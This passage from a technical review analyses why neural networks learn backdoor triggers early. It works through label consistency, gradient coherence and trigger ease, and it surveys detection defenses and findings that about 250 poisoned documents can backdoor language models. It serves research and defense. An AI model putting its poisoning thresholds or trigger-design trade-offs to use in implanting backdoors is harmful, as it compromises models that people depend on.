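The defense handled BadNets, Blend and Trojan well and mostly failed when the trigger appeared with several labels. Qi and colleagues give the same interpretation, that mixed labels make the poisoned examples harder to fit and so undermine a defense that relies on the network learning them first. WaNet fits this pattern on GTSRB. It appears to be an exception on CIFAR-10, but that entry is suspect because the reported standard deviation, 52.6 points, is impossible for three percentages that average 22.1.

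This explanation has more trouble with Dynamic and ISSBA, because the defense failed against them even though their poisoned examples always have the target label. Both attacks generate a different trigger for each picture, so the network has to learn to recognize the type of trigger before it can associate that type with the label. Low poisoning rates may also matter. Li and colleagues saw an early fit for Dynamic with 10% of the pictures poisoned, but Qi and colleagues poisoned only 0.3% for that attack.

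The TaCT attack shows another difficulty in choosing the feature. It gives triggered pictures the target label only if they come from one source class, while triggered pictures from two other classes keep their correct labels. The trigger alone has a consistency of about 0.5, but the combination of trigger and source class has a consistency of 1. If the network must recognize the source class before it can use the combination, it should learn the poisoned examples only after it has developed ordinary object features. Label consistency therefore gives a definite prediction only when combined with an account of which features the network has at a given time.

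### Mislabeling the clean pictures on purpose

If the trigger rule does not depend on clean pictures, training the network on clean pictures with wrong labels should make it worse at classifying them but leave the backdoor in place. Qi and colleagues based a detection method called confusion training on this idea.

They take a network already trained on the poisoned dataset and train it for 6,000 more steps. Each step uses one batch from the poisoned dataset and one batch from a separate set of 2,000 clean pictures, to which they assign random wrong labels. The mislabeled batch counts 19 times as much toward the loss. They draw new wrong labels at every step so that the network can't memorize them. Afterward, they check for which examples in the poisoned dataset the network still predicts the given label. Most of these examples should be poisoned.

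On CIFAR-10, confusion training caught 96% to 100% of the poisoned examples in each of the 11 attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean ones. It caught all the poisoned examples in both clean-label attacks. On ImageNet, it caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned examples in each of three attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the clean pictures.

The low false-alarm rates make the separation look better than it is. Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure for six rounds, starting each new round from a smaller set of low-loss examples, which raises the share of poisoned ones. They also flag examples only in classes that look like possible targets. On CIFAR-10, the true target class holds about a tenth of the clean pictures. If the filter selects only that class, an overall false-alarm rate of 3.5% means that the network still fitted about a third of the clean pictures in it.

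They also analyze a simplified model that makes the mechanism easy to see. The inputs are long vectors. One class has a raised average in the first $k$ coordinates, the other has a raised average in the next $k$, and the trigger adds a constant $\mu$ to a third block of $k$ coordinates. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ scores an input by $\theta \cdot x$, so the trigger changes the score by

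$$\mu \sum_{j \in \text{trigger block}} \theta_j.$$

Clean inputs contain only random noise in the trigger block. When the defender trains on clean inputs with flipped labels, the weights in the two class blocks change systematically, but the changes in the trigger block mostly average out. The classifier therefore loses its ability to distinguish the classes before it loses its response to the trigger. In a real network, the same internal features may respond to both objects and triggers, so the separation may be less clear. Qi and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for deep networks.

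In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) obtained the same effect without further training on poisoned examples. They took a finished backdoored network and briefly trained it on up to 2,000 clean pictures with wrong labels, changing the parameters only slightly at each step. The network lost its accuracy on ordinary pictures but still responded to the trigger. By default, they moved every label to the next class in the list, so the errors followed a consistent rule. The backdoor's survival therefore doesn't depend on the wrong labels being random.

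Xie and colleagues call the altered network a backdoor expert, and it can help detect triggered pictures after deployment. The expert no longer recognizes ordinary objects, so if it assigns high confidence to the same class as the original network, the picture probably contains a trigger. Against the Blend attack, the expert alone separated triggered from clean pictures with an AUROC of about 95%. When combined with a copy of the original network trained further on correctly labeled clean pictures, it averaged an AUROC of 99.0% across 12 attacks, with 99.0% for CL and 99.8% for SIG.

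The second network in that combination is useful because further training on correctly labeled clean pictures tends to weaken the backdoor. No clean picture contradicts the trigger rule, but training on clean pictures can still change parameters that the backdoor uses, and without poisoned examples nothing restores those parameters.

The all-to-all attack complicates the explanation further. The attacker adds the trigger to pictures of every class and moves each label to the next class. The trigger alone then predicts almost nothing about the label, so the network also has to recognize the object. Confusion training still caught 86.6% of the poisoned examples, although this backdoor should have disappeared if mislabeling destroyed all knowledge of objects. Qi and colleagues suggest that poisoned pictures always look different enough from clean ones to remain learnable. On that view, a backdoor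 can survive mislabeling without a single trigger-to-label rule, as long as the network can treat triggered pictures separately.

Both methods begin after the network has learned the backdoor, so they can show whether it survives but not how early it appears. They support the claim that random errors on clean pictures barely conflict with the trigger rule.

### Repetition as well as consistency

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to text classifiers. Earlier work on language models used "memorization" for whole training examples, such as a passage that a model can reproduce. Wang and colleagues extend the term to elements of a text, such as a word, phrase, sentence structure or writing style. They say a model has memorized a trigger if adding it to a text changes the prediction to the target class with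 probability at least $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ means stronger memorization.

They measure how often an element $e$ repeats by its duplication frequency,

$$Q(e) = \frac{N_e}{|D|},$$

where $N_e$ is the number of training texts that contain the element and $|D|$ is the total number of texts. For a trigger without cover examples, this is just the poisoning rate, provided the trigger doesn't also occur naturally. They prove an upper bound on the expected loss for new texts that contain the trigger, measured against the target label. The bound falls as the duplication frequency rises. A lower bound on the error doesn't follow from this, so a rare trigger may still work, and the theorem concerns the trained model, not the speed of learning.

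Frequency alone can't identify a trigger. The word "the" appears in most English texts, but it appears with every label. To find backdoors, Wang and colleagues therefore list the frequent elements, then add each one to texts that lack it and check whether the model switches to one particular class. After removing the training texts with confirmed triggers and retraining, they cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about eight and lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy.

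Image attacks also need some form of repetition, but apparently the trigger doesn't have to be identical in every picture. Wang and colleagues argue that text attacks with a different trigger for each input succeed only if the attacker controls the training process. The image attacks Dynamic and ISSBA also use a different trigger for each input, but Qi and colleagues measured success rates of 99.3% and 100% for them on an undefended CIFAR-10 network when the attacker changed only the training data. The network must therefore learn something more abstract from those pictures than a particular arrangement of pixels.

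How early a network learns backdoor examples depends on their number as well as their label consistency. Li and colleagues saw loss fall faster at higher poisoning rates of BadNets. Label consistency can't explain this difference, because the trigger was always paired with the same label, whatever the rate. More poisoned examples presumably speed up learning because each one adds to the same change in the network's parameters.

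## Second explanation: the gradients of poisoned examples agree

All poisoned examples share a trigger and a label, so a training step that fits one of them also lowers the loss on the others. This gradient coherence can explain how a network learns 5,000 poisoned pictures before 45,000 clean ones.

### Counting supporters

An attacker who poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, drawing evenly from all ten classes, creates 5,000 poisoned pictures and leaves 4,500 clean ones in each class. The poisoned group is slightly larger than any clean class. The poisoned pictures also share the same pattern, whereas clean pictures of frogs differ in color, pose and background.

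The last-layer formula used for the 100 cats lets us calculate this. Suppose two frogs have similarity $s$ in the network's features, a frog and any other object have similarity zero, and the trigger adds $\tau$ to the similarity of any two poisoned pictures. In an untrained network, the agreement between two pictures' last-layer gradients is 0.9 times their similarity if their labels match and −0.1 times their similarity if their labels differ.

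A poisoned frog labeled "airplane" shares its trigger with all 5,000 poisoned pictures, whose gradients together push it toward that label by $5{,}000 \times 0.9\tau = 4{,}500\tau$. Its resemblance to other frogs adds nothing, because the 500 poisoned frogs push it toward "airplane" as strongly as the 4,500 clean frogs push it away ($450s - 450s = 0$). A clean frog is pushed toward its own label by the clean frogs and away from it by the poisoned ones, for a total of $4{,}500 \times 0.9s - 500 \times 0.1s = 4{,}000s$. The first step therefore lowers the loss more on the poisoned frog than on the clean one if $\tau$ is larger than about $0.9s$.

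At lower poisoning rates, the trigger has fewer supporters and the clean frogs outweigh the poisoned ones. The same calculation gives these thresholds:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Smallest $\tau$ that puts the poisoned frog ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | $0.9s$ |
| 5% | 2,500 | $2s$ |
| 1% | 500 | $11s$ |
| 0.1% | 50 | $111s$ |

These numbers apply only to the first step and the last layer, and $\tau$ can grow quickly once the earlier layers start to respond to the trigger.

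A small part of the poisoned examples' lead doesn't depend on the trigger. At 10% poisoning, 19% of the training set is labeled "airplane" and each other label makes up 9%. A network that ignored the pictures and output these frequencies would have an average loss of 1.66 on the poisoned examples and 2.33 on the clean ones.

### A race between features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) analyzes the competition beyond the first step in a simplified two-layer network. Each of the $n$ training pictures consists of patches, and one patch contains one of $K$ equally common object features. In $n_p$ pictures, the attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger and changes the label. The object features are vectors of length $\|u\|$, the trigger is a vector of length $\|v\|$, and all of these vectors are at right angles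 to one another.

Let $g$ be the response of one of the network's filters to the trigger. While $g$ is small, it grows at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{n_p}{n}\,\|v\|^2 g^2.$$

The $g^2$ means that growth speeds up as the response gets stronger. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned the trigger, and the same steps give the time for an object feature:

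$$T_{\text{trigger}} \approx \frac{n}{n_p\,\sigma_0 \|v\|^3}, \qquad T_{\text{object}} \approx \frac{nK}{(n-n_p)\,\sigma_0 \|u\|^3},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the random starting weights. When poisoned pictures are rare, the trigger comes first if $(\|v\|/\|u\|)^3$ is well above $n/(n_p K)$.

Li and Liu describe this as a race between the $n_p$ pictures that contain the trigger and the roughly $n/K$ that contain any one object feature. $K$, the number of object features, represents how varied the clean pictures are. With 1% poisoning and 100 object features, the trigger and the object features are about evenly matched if they have the same length. With only ten object features, the trigger has to be a little over twice as long to match them. Length is cubed in this comparison because of the activation function that Li and Liu chose, so the exact trade-off between a feature's length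 and the number of pictures containing it won't carry over to other networks.

They also trained a real network on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack at a 5% poisoning rate. During the first five epochs, the loss fell faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, and the average gradient of the poisoned pictures was longer. That fits the theory, but the length of an average gradient depends on both the length of the individual gradients and how closely their directions agree. A hundred gradients of length 1 average to length 1 if they are identical and to length 0.1 if they are all at right angles to each other.

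### What the gradient measurements show

Wu and colleagues measured agreement more directly, with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR). For a parameter $k$ and a group of examples, it is

$$r_k = \frac{(\text{mean of } g_{i,k})^2}{\text{variance of } g_{i,k}},$$

where $g_{i,k}$ is the gradient of example $i$ for that parameter. The ratio is high when most examples push the parameter the same way. Wu and colleagues averaged it over all parameters of an 18-layer network during training on CIFAR-10. They also recorded gradient norms (lengths) and the forgetting ratio, the share of examples that the network forgot from one epoch to the next. They recorded the loss for three attacks but the other measures only for Blend, at several poisoning rates and trigger strengths.

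| Measure | Attacks | Poisoned compared with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | BadNets, Blend, SIG | falls faster in most settings, and faster still with a higher rate or stronger trigger |
| Forgetting ratio | Blend | falls as rate and trigger strength rise, and is below the clean ratio only when both are high enough |
| GSNR | Blend | much higher in every setting, especially early |
| Gradient norm | Blend | much larger in every setting, especially early |

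Wu and colleagues attribute the high GSNR of the poisoned examples to their labels, which all push the network toward one class, while the labels of the clean examples push it toward ten. This is plausible, but it makes the comparison uneven, because clean airplanes also share a label and their GSNR would probably be higher than that of all clean examples together. Isolating the trigger's effect would require comparing the poisoned examples with a single clean class.

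The GSNR was high even when only 0.1% of the pictures were poisoned. Wu and colleagues point out that so few examples can't dominate the updates, however well their gradients agree. Chatterjee and Zielinski measure how many examples each example helps. For one parameter and a group of $n$ examples, this number is $n\,r_k/(1+r_k)$. With a GSNR of $r_k = 0.1$, each poisoned example helps about 455 in a group of 5,000, but fewer than five in a group of 50.

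Small groups can also have a high GSNR by chance. Fifty unrelated gradients have a GSNR of about 0.02, while 50,000 have a GSNR of about 0.00002, because the average of unrelated gradients is never exactly zero and is usually further from zero in a smaller group. Unless the poisoned and clean samples contain the same number of examples, part of the gap at 0.1% is an artifact.

Wu and colleagues' explanation for the gradient norms is harder to accept. They say that the poisoned pictures come from many classes and look very different, so pushing them all toward one class must take large gradients. But differences in appearance should also make the gradients point in different directions, which would lower the GSNR. The two explanations are compatible only if the trigger and the label produce a strong gradient component that the poisoned examples share, and the objects in the pictures add a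 component that varies between examples.

Large norms have a simpler explanation, which is that large errors produce large gradients. A network that is starting to recognize frogs makes a large error on a frog labeled "airplane". Randomly mislabeled examples have large gradients for the same reason, yet the network learns them late, so a large norm is weak evidence for early learning. If Wu and colleagues took the norm of each group's average gradient, as Li and Liu did, that norm would again partly measure how well the gradients within the group agree.

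Their results also show that the poisoning rate can matter a lot. When they applied Anti-Backdoor Learning to the clean-label attack CL, all 500 pictures it collected for low early loss were poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate, but none were at 5%. This difference probably exaggerates the change in learning order, since a modest shift in the overlapping losses of clean and poisoned pictures can replace every picture in the lowest 1%. Also, a clean-label attack poisons only pictures from the target class. At 10%, the 5,000 poisoned pictures make up that entire class, so no clean pictures of it are left to compete with them.

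### Poisoned gradients against clean gradients

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared poisoned pictures with clean ones, rather than with one another, by measuring the angle between the two groups' average gradients. They call this orthogonality and treat about 70 degrees or more as close to a right angle. Their linearity score measures how well a straight-line fit predicts the response of the neurons most active on poisoned pictures when the input changes slightly, with 1 being a perfect fit.

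They describe backdoor learning as a two-stage process in which the network learns the backdoor within a few epochs and then gradually learns the clean task. The table gives some of their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, epoch 10 | Attack success, epoch 10 | Linearity, epoch 10 | Angle, epoch 10 | Angle, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71% | 100% | 0.99 | 72° | 79° |
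| Blend | 78% | 100% | 0.99 | 61° | 73° |
| SIG | 75% | 98% | 0.73 | 59° | 72° |
| WaNet | 82% | 95% | 0.83 | 62° | 65° |
| Composite | 82% | 93% | 0.72 | 40° | 43° |

The stages overlap more than you would expect from the name. By epoch 10, the network's accuracy on clean pictures was already close to the 78% of a network trained without poison. Accuracy and attack success are also different kinds of score, so the gap between them doesn't measure the order in which the network learns.

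To check the description, Zhang and colleagues trained a network for ten epochs on data poisoned with BadNets and then for 100 epochs on clean data alone. The attack success rate stayed at 100%. Their theory explains this with a linear approximation of the network. If $\theta_b$ are the parameters after the backdoor stage and $\theta_c$ those after the clean stage, the output on a triggered picture $x$ is

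$$f(x,\theta_c) \approx f(x,\theta_b) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_b),\ \theta_c - \theta_b \rangle.$$

If the change made by clean training is at right angles to the gradient of that output, the last term is zero and the backdoor survives.

The angles help explain why poisoned examples behave differently from random errors. An angle below 90 degrees means a positive inner product, so steps on clean pictures also slightly lower the poisoned loss. For random errors, Feng and Tu found that the average gradient pointed almost directly against the clean one for much of training. The two results come from different networks and stages of training, but the contrast is large.

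Orthogonality doesn't explain why networks learn backdoor examples before clean ones. The Composite attack, which uses a combination of ordinary objects as its trigger, has an angle of only 40 degrees, yet it reached 93% success by epoch 10. When Zhang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of a patch trigger from 1% to 50%, the angle only rose from 78 to 80 degrees. Li and colleagues found that networks learn the trigger faster at higher poisoning rates, so something other than this angle must account for the faster learning.

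If the network processes a trigger almost linearly, the poisoned gradients could also keep pointing the same way from step to step, as they would in a linear model, instead of agreeing only at the start.

### Share of the batch or number of examples

In the one-step formula, the push from the poisoned examples depends on their share of the batch. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) lists the fraction of poisoned examples, trigger size and model complexity among the main factors in whether a backdoor works. But in a training set of fixed size, the fraction of poisoned examples rises with their number, so varying the number can't separate the two effects.

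In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training text. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish into each training set. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 weren't enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

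This looks like trouble for an account based on shares, since a share about 20 times smaller worked just as well. But the one-step formula gives the push *per step*. With a fixed batch size and step size, the total push over training is proportional to

$$\text{steps} \times \text{poisoned examples per step} = \text{poisoned examples seen}.$$

The amount of clean data doesn't matter as long as training on it doesn't affect the backdoor. This assumption is only roughly true, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that switches the model's output from English to German.

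Their finding concerns whether the backdoor eventually works, not learning order. The number of poisoned examples can determine whether it works, but the results suggest that making them a smaller share of the data delays the backdoor relative to the clean task. The backdoor took hold at a similar fraction of training in all models, after a similar number of poisoned documents. Halfway through training, each model given 250 poisoned documents had seen about 125 of them, but the smallest model had read about 6 billion tokens (word pieces) and the largest about 130 billion. The largest model had therefore learned from far more clean text by the time the backdoor took hold.

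An experiment by Li and Liu on MNIST shows a similar pattern in a much smaller network. They varied the size of the training set and tested poisoning rates from 1% to 10%.

| Training pictures | Lowest rate with over 95% attack success | Poisoned pictures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none (69% success at 10%) | – |
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

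The poisoning rate needed for success halved, while the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed between 160 and 200. The smallest set was an exception, because 200 poisoned pictures weren't enough. At a fixed set size, a higher rate still made the attack succeed sooner. With 10,000 pictures, attack success stayed above 95% from epoch 18 at a 2% rate and from epoch 9 at a 10% rate.

In the language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed them densely into batches. The simple sum doesn't account for this either, since it implies that ten poisoned examples have the same effect in one batch as in ten. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. The accelerating growth in Li and Liu's model would produce such an effect, because the network can't learn from one example in a batch before it computes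 the gradients of the others.

A higher share of poisoned examples can even prevent a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor when used alone for further training, yet reliably create one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The paper explains that poisoned examples alone leave it ambiguous which feature goes with the unwanted behavior. In gradient terms, the gradients of poisoned examples agree on everything the examples share, including the task and format, and the gradients of clean examples oppose the parts unrelated to the trigger. Agreement among poisoned examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the network learns the trigger.

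### Is coherence a cause?

In the supporter count, the agreement between two poisoned pictures comes from $\tau$, which describes how the network represents the trigger, and from a factor that depends on whether their labels match. $\tau$ is part of the claim that the trigger is an easy feature, and the label factor is part of label consistency. If nothing else produces the agreement, coherence is just the effect of a shared trigger and a shared label on the gradients.

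To show that gradient agreement has an effect of its own, an experiment would have to change the agreement while keeping the trigger and labels the same. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) comes closest. The attack makes small changes to correctly labeled training pictures, without adding the trigger, so that their gradients align with the gradient that would teach a network to misclassify pictures with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a basic version reached 34% attack success. A version that chose the pictures more carefully and updated the changes against retrained networks reached 85%, and its gradients stayed better aligned during training.

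The result suggests that aligned gradients can create a backdoor without a visible shared trigger. It is weaker evidence that alignment *among* poisoned examples matters, because the measurement compares each example with the attacker's goal rather than with the others. The better version also changed different pictures, and the experiment didn't track learning order.

Agreement isn't necessary for a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can implant one if the attacker makes its pattern strong enough. With only one poisoned example, there are no other poisoned gradients to agree with, so the whole push comes from the term $\|g_i\|^2$, the squared norm of the example's own gradient.

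In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derive how the trigger's strength trades off against the share of poisoned examples in a small, exactly solvable model. If the model's features are fixed, the attack's success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$, where $\pi$ is the share of poisoned examples in the source class and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. An attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. This matches the supporter count, where the push through the trigger is the number of poisoned examples times $\tau$, and $\tau$ grows with the square of the strength. If the model can also learn a feature tuned to the trigger, success depends on $\pi\alpha^4$, and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. These results describe the trained model, not the speed of learning.

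Coherence is therefore best understood as the mechanism through which the trigger and the label act. Unlike label consistency, it provides a way to combine the number of poisoned examples with the strength of the trigger. But it takes $\tau$ as given, and $\tau$ can differ greatly between a bold checkerboard and faint stripes even when both always appear with the same label on the same number of pictures.

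## Third explanation: the trigger is an easy feature

Networks may learn some triggers sooner than others because those triggers are easier to detect. Li and colleagues say that the backdoor task is much easier than the clean task, but their main evidence is that loss falls quickly on backdoor examples, which is what needs explaining. The explanation needs a measure of ease that doesn't depend on learning speed.

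Researchers have used "easy" in at least three senses. A feature can be simple, so that a simple function of the input detects it. It can be large, so that it changes the input much more than other features do. Or it can be low-frequency, so that it varies slowly across the input. A feature can be easy in one sense but not in another. For example, a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide is simple to detect, but it has the highest frequency that an image can contain.

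### Simple and complicated features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces needed to separate the classes using that feature. A feature needs one piece if a single straight cut separates the two classes, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands along it. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the features that need the fewest pieces.

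In one experiment, researchers made each picture by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The first class always had a zero above an automobile, and the second always had a one above a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, and a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. The researchers trained four standard networks on 50,000 of the stacked pictures, then swapped one half of each test picture with the same half of another random picture. Swapping the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while swapping the photographs had no effect on their predictions.

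The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. In artificial data, Shah and colleagues combined one linear feature that could predict 95% of the labels with many seven-band features that could each predict every label. Small networks relied only on the linear feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. They reached 100% when the linear feature was removed from the data.

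These experiments tested networks after training, so they don't directly show the order of learning. Shah and colleagues also analyzed the start of training for a network with one hidden layer and inputs that contain one linear feature and one three-band feature. They proved that after a fixed number of steps, the network has learned the linear feature, while its weights for the three-band feature have hardly moved. This holds even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews other evidence that networks learn simple functions before complex ones.

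A fixed patch in a fixed corner is simple in this sense, because a weighted sum of a few pixels can detect it. The triggers in the Dynamic and ISSBA attacks vary between pictures, so no such sum can detect them. This may help explain why Anti-Backdoor Learning mostly failed against these attacks.

How easy a trigger is to learn also depends on the labels. Suppose the attacker adds the same patch to sevens labeled "1" and to ones labeled "7". No linear classifier can learn this rule, because the patch would have to raise the score for "1" on some pictures and lower it on others. *Backdoor Learning Curves* used a separate patch for each class for this reason.

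Every stacked picture contained both features, and both always indicated the same label. In a dataset with a 10% poisoning rate, by contrast, 90% of the pictures have no trigger, so the network still has to learn about objects. Simplicity bias therefore predicts that the network learns the trigger first, but not that it ignores everything else.

The measure is also harder to apply to ordinary photographs, because the linear pieces needed to recognize a frog are hard to count, whereas the attacker defines the trigger exactly. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition.

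### Available and predictive features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, which is close to label consistency. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

They built inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features. Each feature had its own direction in the input, scaled by an amplification factor $a$. They compared how much a trained network relied on each feature with how much the statistically best classifier would. Networks relied too heavily on the more amplified feature, sometimes even when it was the less predictive one. In one setting, the amplification factor was 64 times as large for a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 as for one with a predictivity of 0.9, and the network relied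 on the less predictive feature more than the best classifier would.

The same happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network) on images of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape's color, even when the smaller shape's color was more predictive.

Their theory shows how the two properties combine. Let $d_i$ be the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either class average of feature $i$, in standard deviations. Predictivity rises with $d_i$: it is 0.5 at $d_i = 0$, 0.6 at 0.25 and 0.9 at 1.28. In a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common nonlinear type), the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

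$$a_i\, d_i.$$

A feature with a predictivity of 0.6 therefore needs about five times the amplification of one with 0.9 to have the same influence. If the predictivity is 0.5, the product is zero at any amplification. The derivation approximates the network and assumes little variation within each class, so the exact trade-off won't hold for an image classifier.

The product answers an obvious objection to the third explanation, that an easy feature which predicts no label gives the network nothing to learn. Suppose someone adds a checkerboard to 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 500 from each class, and leaves their labels correct. The checkerboard is as easy to detect as in a backdoor attack. In the earlier count of supporters, each of these pictures now shares its label with 500 others (counting itself) and differs from 4,500. The push through the trigger is

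$$(500 \times 0.9 - 4{,}500 \times 0.1)\,\tau = 0,$$

compared with $4{,}500\tau$ when all 5,000 have the target label. The objection is right that ease alone isn't enough. But it leaves open the possibility that ease determines how quickly a network learns a trigger once the labels make it useful.

In practice, the two properties may not be independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability in trained models and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the amplification themselves.

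They also found that linear models had almost no bias toward amplified features. Linear models can still learn features at different speeds. With squared error and independent features, gradient descent reduces the error along a feature at a rate proportional to $a^2$, so doubling the amplification makes learning four times as fast. The less amplified feature catches up if training continues long enough, so a finished model can show no bias even though it learned one feature well before the other.

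### Trigger size and model complexity

*Backdoor Learning Curves* measures how readily a model takes up a backdoor by gradually increasing the weight of the poisoned examples. For each weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the parameters are

$$w^\star(\beta) = \arg\min_w \; L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ is the poisoned data, and $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$ is a regularization term that penalizes large parameters. The learning curve plots the loss on triggered test pictures, $L_{\text{trig}}$, against $\beta$. Its slope at the start, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is

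$$s = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\left.\frac{dL_{\text{trig}}}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}\right).$$

A slope near 1 means that the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have very little weight. The paper calls this fast learning, but the horizontal axis shows weight, not training time, and every point on the curve describes a fully trained model.

The main experiments used simple classifiers on pairs of classes, with 1,500 training images per pair. The curves fell faster with larger patches, more visible triggers and a larger share of poisoned examples. They also fell faster for more complex models, such as those with weaker regularization.

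The paper also covers networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ten of its classes. The attack was all-to-all, so it had no single target class. The slopes below use a weight of $\beta = 0.01$ to approximate the start of the curve.

| Network | Epochs | Slope, 5% poisoned | Slope, 15% poisoned | Attack success, 5% | Attack success, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9955 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
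| ResNet-18 | 50 | 0.9986 | 0.9987 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 0.9965 | 0.9966 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9992 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

The slopes look almost identical because the rescaling squeezes large values together. Undoing it shows that a weight of 0.01 cut the loss on triggered pictures by about 1.4 in the first row and about 8 in the last, both at 5% poisoning. So the deeper network with more training learned the backdoor more readily. But a steep initial slope doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will work reliably. Tripling the share of poisoned examples left the slope unchanged but more than doubled attack success in the first row.

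These networks recognized the clean classes before fine-tuning, so the results can't show whether a network would learn the trigger or the objects first.

Some strongly regularized classifiers, particularly support vector machines with smooth decision boundaries, were accurate on clean pictures, but the trigger rarely changed their predictions. This seems to count against the idea that triggers are simply easier to learn than objects. If the trigger were easier in every sense, a restricted model should learn it before the clean task.

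The size of the trigger may resolve this difficulty. To raise its score by an amount $m$ when a trigger $v$ is present, a linear classifier needs weights of length at least $m/\|v\|$. A white 3×3 patch on a black background changes nine pixels and has length 3, while a 6×6 patch has length 6 and needs weights only half as long. Regularization penalizes long weights, so a small patch can be simple to detect but hard to learn. This is consistent with the finding that larger or more visible triggers left fewer settings in which a model was both accurate and resistant. The result shows that not every trigger is easier to learn than every object for every model, but triggers may still be easy for ordinary networks, which are much less restricted.

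### When a stronger trigger leaves a weaker backdoor

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh et al., 2026) shows that strengthening a trigger can weaken the backdoor, even if larger triggers are easier to learn.

Their model has two classes of inputs, with averages $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same bell-shaped variation around them. The attacker adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to some inputs from the negative class and labels them positive, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. These altered inputs make up a share $r$ of the training set. The defender trains a regularized linear classifier with score $\theta \cdot x$. The theory assumes a high-dimensional setting, where the number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, and a trigger that is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes.

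The backdoor depends on $v \cdot \theta$, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction. For squared error, Flynn and colleagues show that this weight is approximately

$$v\cdot\theta \approx \frac{r q\,\bigl(1 + 2(1-r)m\bigr)\,\alpha}{1 + m + r q\,\bigl(1 + (1-r)m\bigr)\,\alpha^2}.$$

The number $m$ measures how well separated the classes are, and $q$ is larger when clean inputs vary less in the trigger direction. If regularization is very weak and there are more examples than dimensions, $q$ is 1 divided by the variance in that direction.

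The numerator grows with $\alpha$ and the denominator with $\alpha^2$, so as $\alpha$ increases, the weight rises, peaks and then falls toward zero. A weak trigger has too little effect on training to produce a large weight. A very strong one changes the poisoned inputs so much that even a tiny weight classifies them as positive, so training doesn't increase the weight further.

An example with 5% poisoning and $m = q = 1$ shows how this affects an attack. The classifier is trained to give poisoned inputs a score of 1. The last column gives the average score of new negative inputs with a trigger of strength 4.5, and the attack works on average if that score is positive.

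| Trigger strength in training | Weight on the trigger | Average score at training strength | Average score at strength 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.42 |

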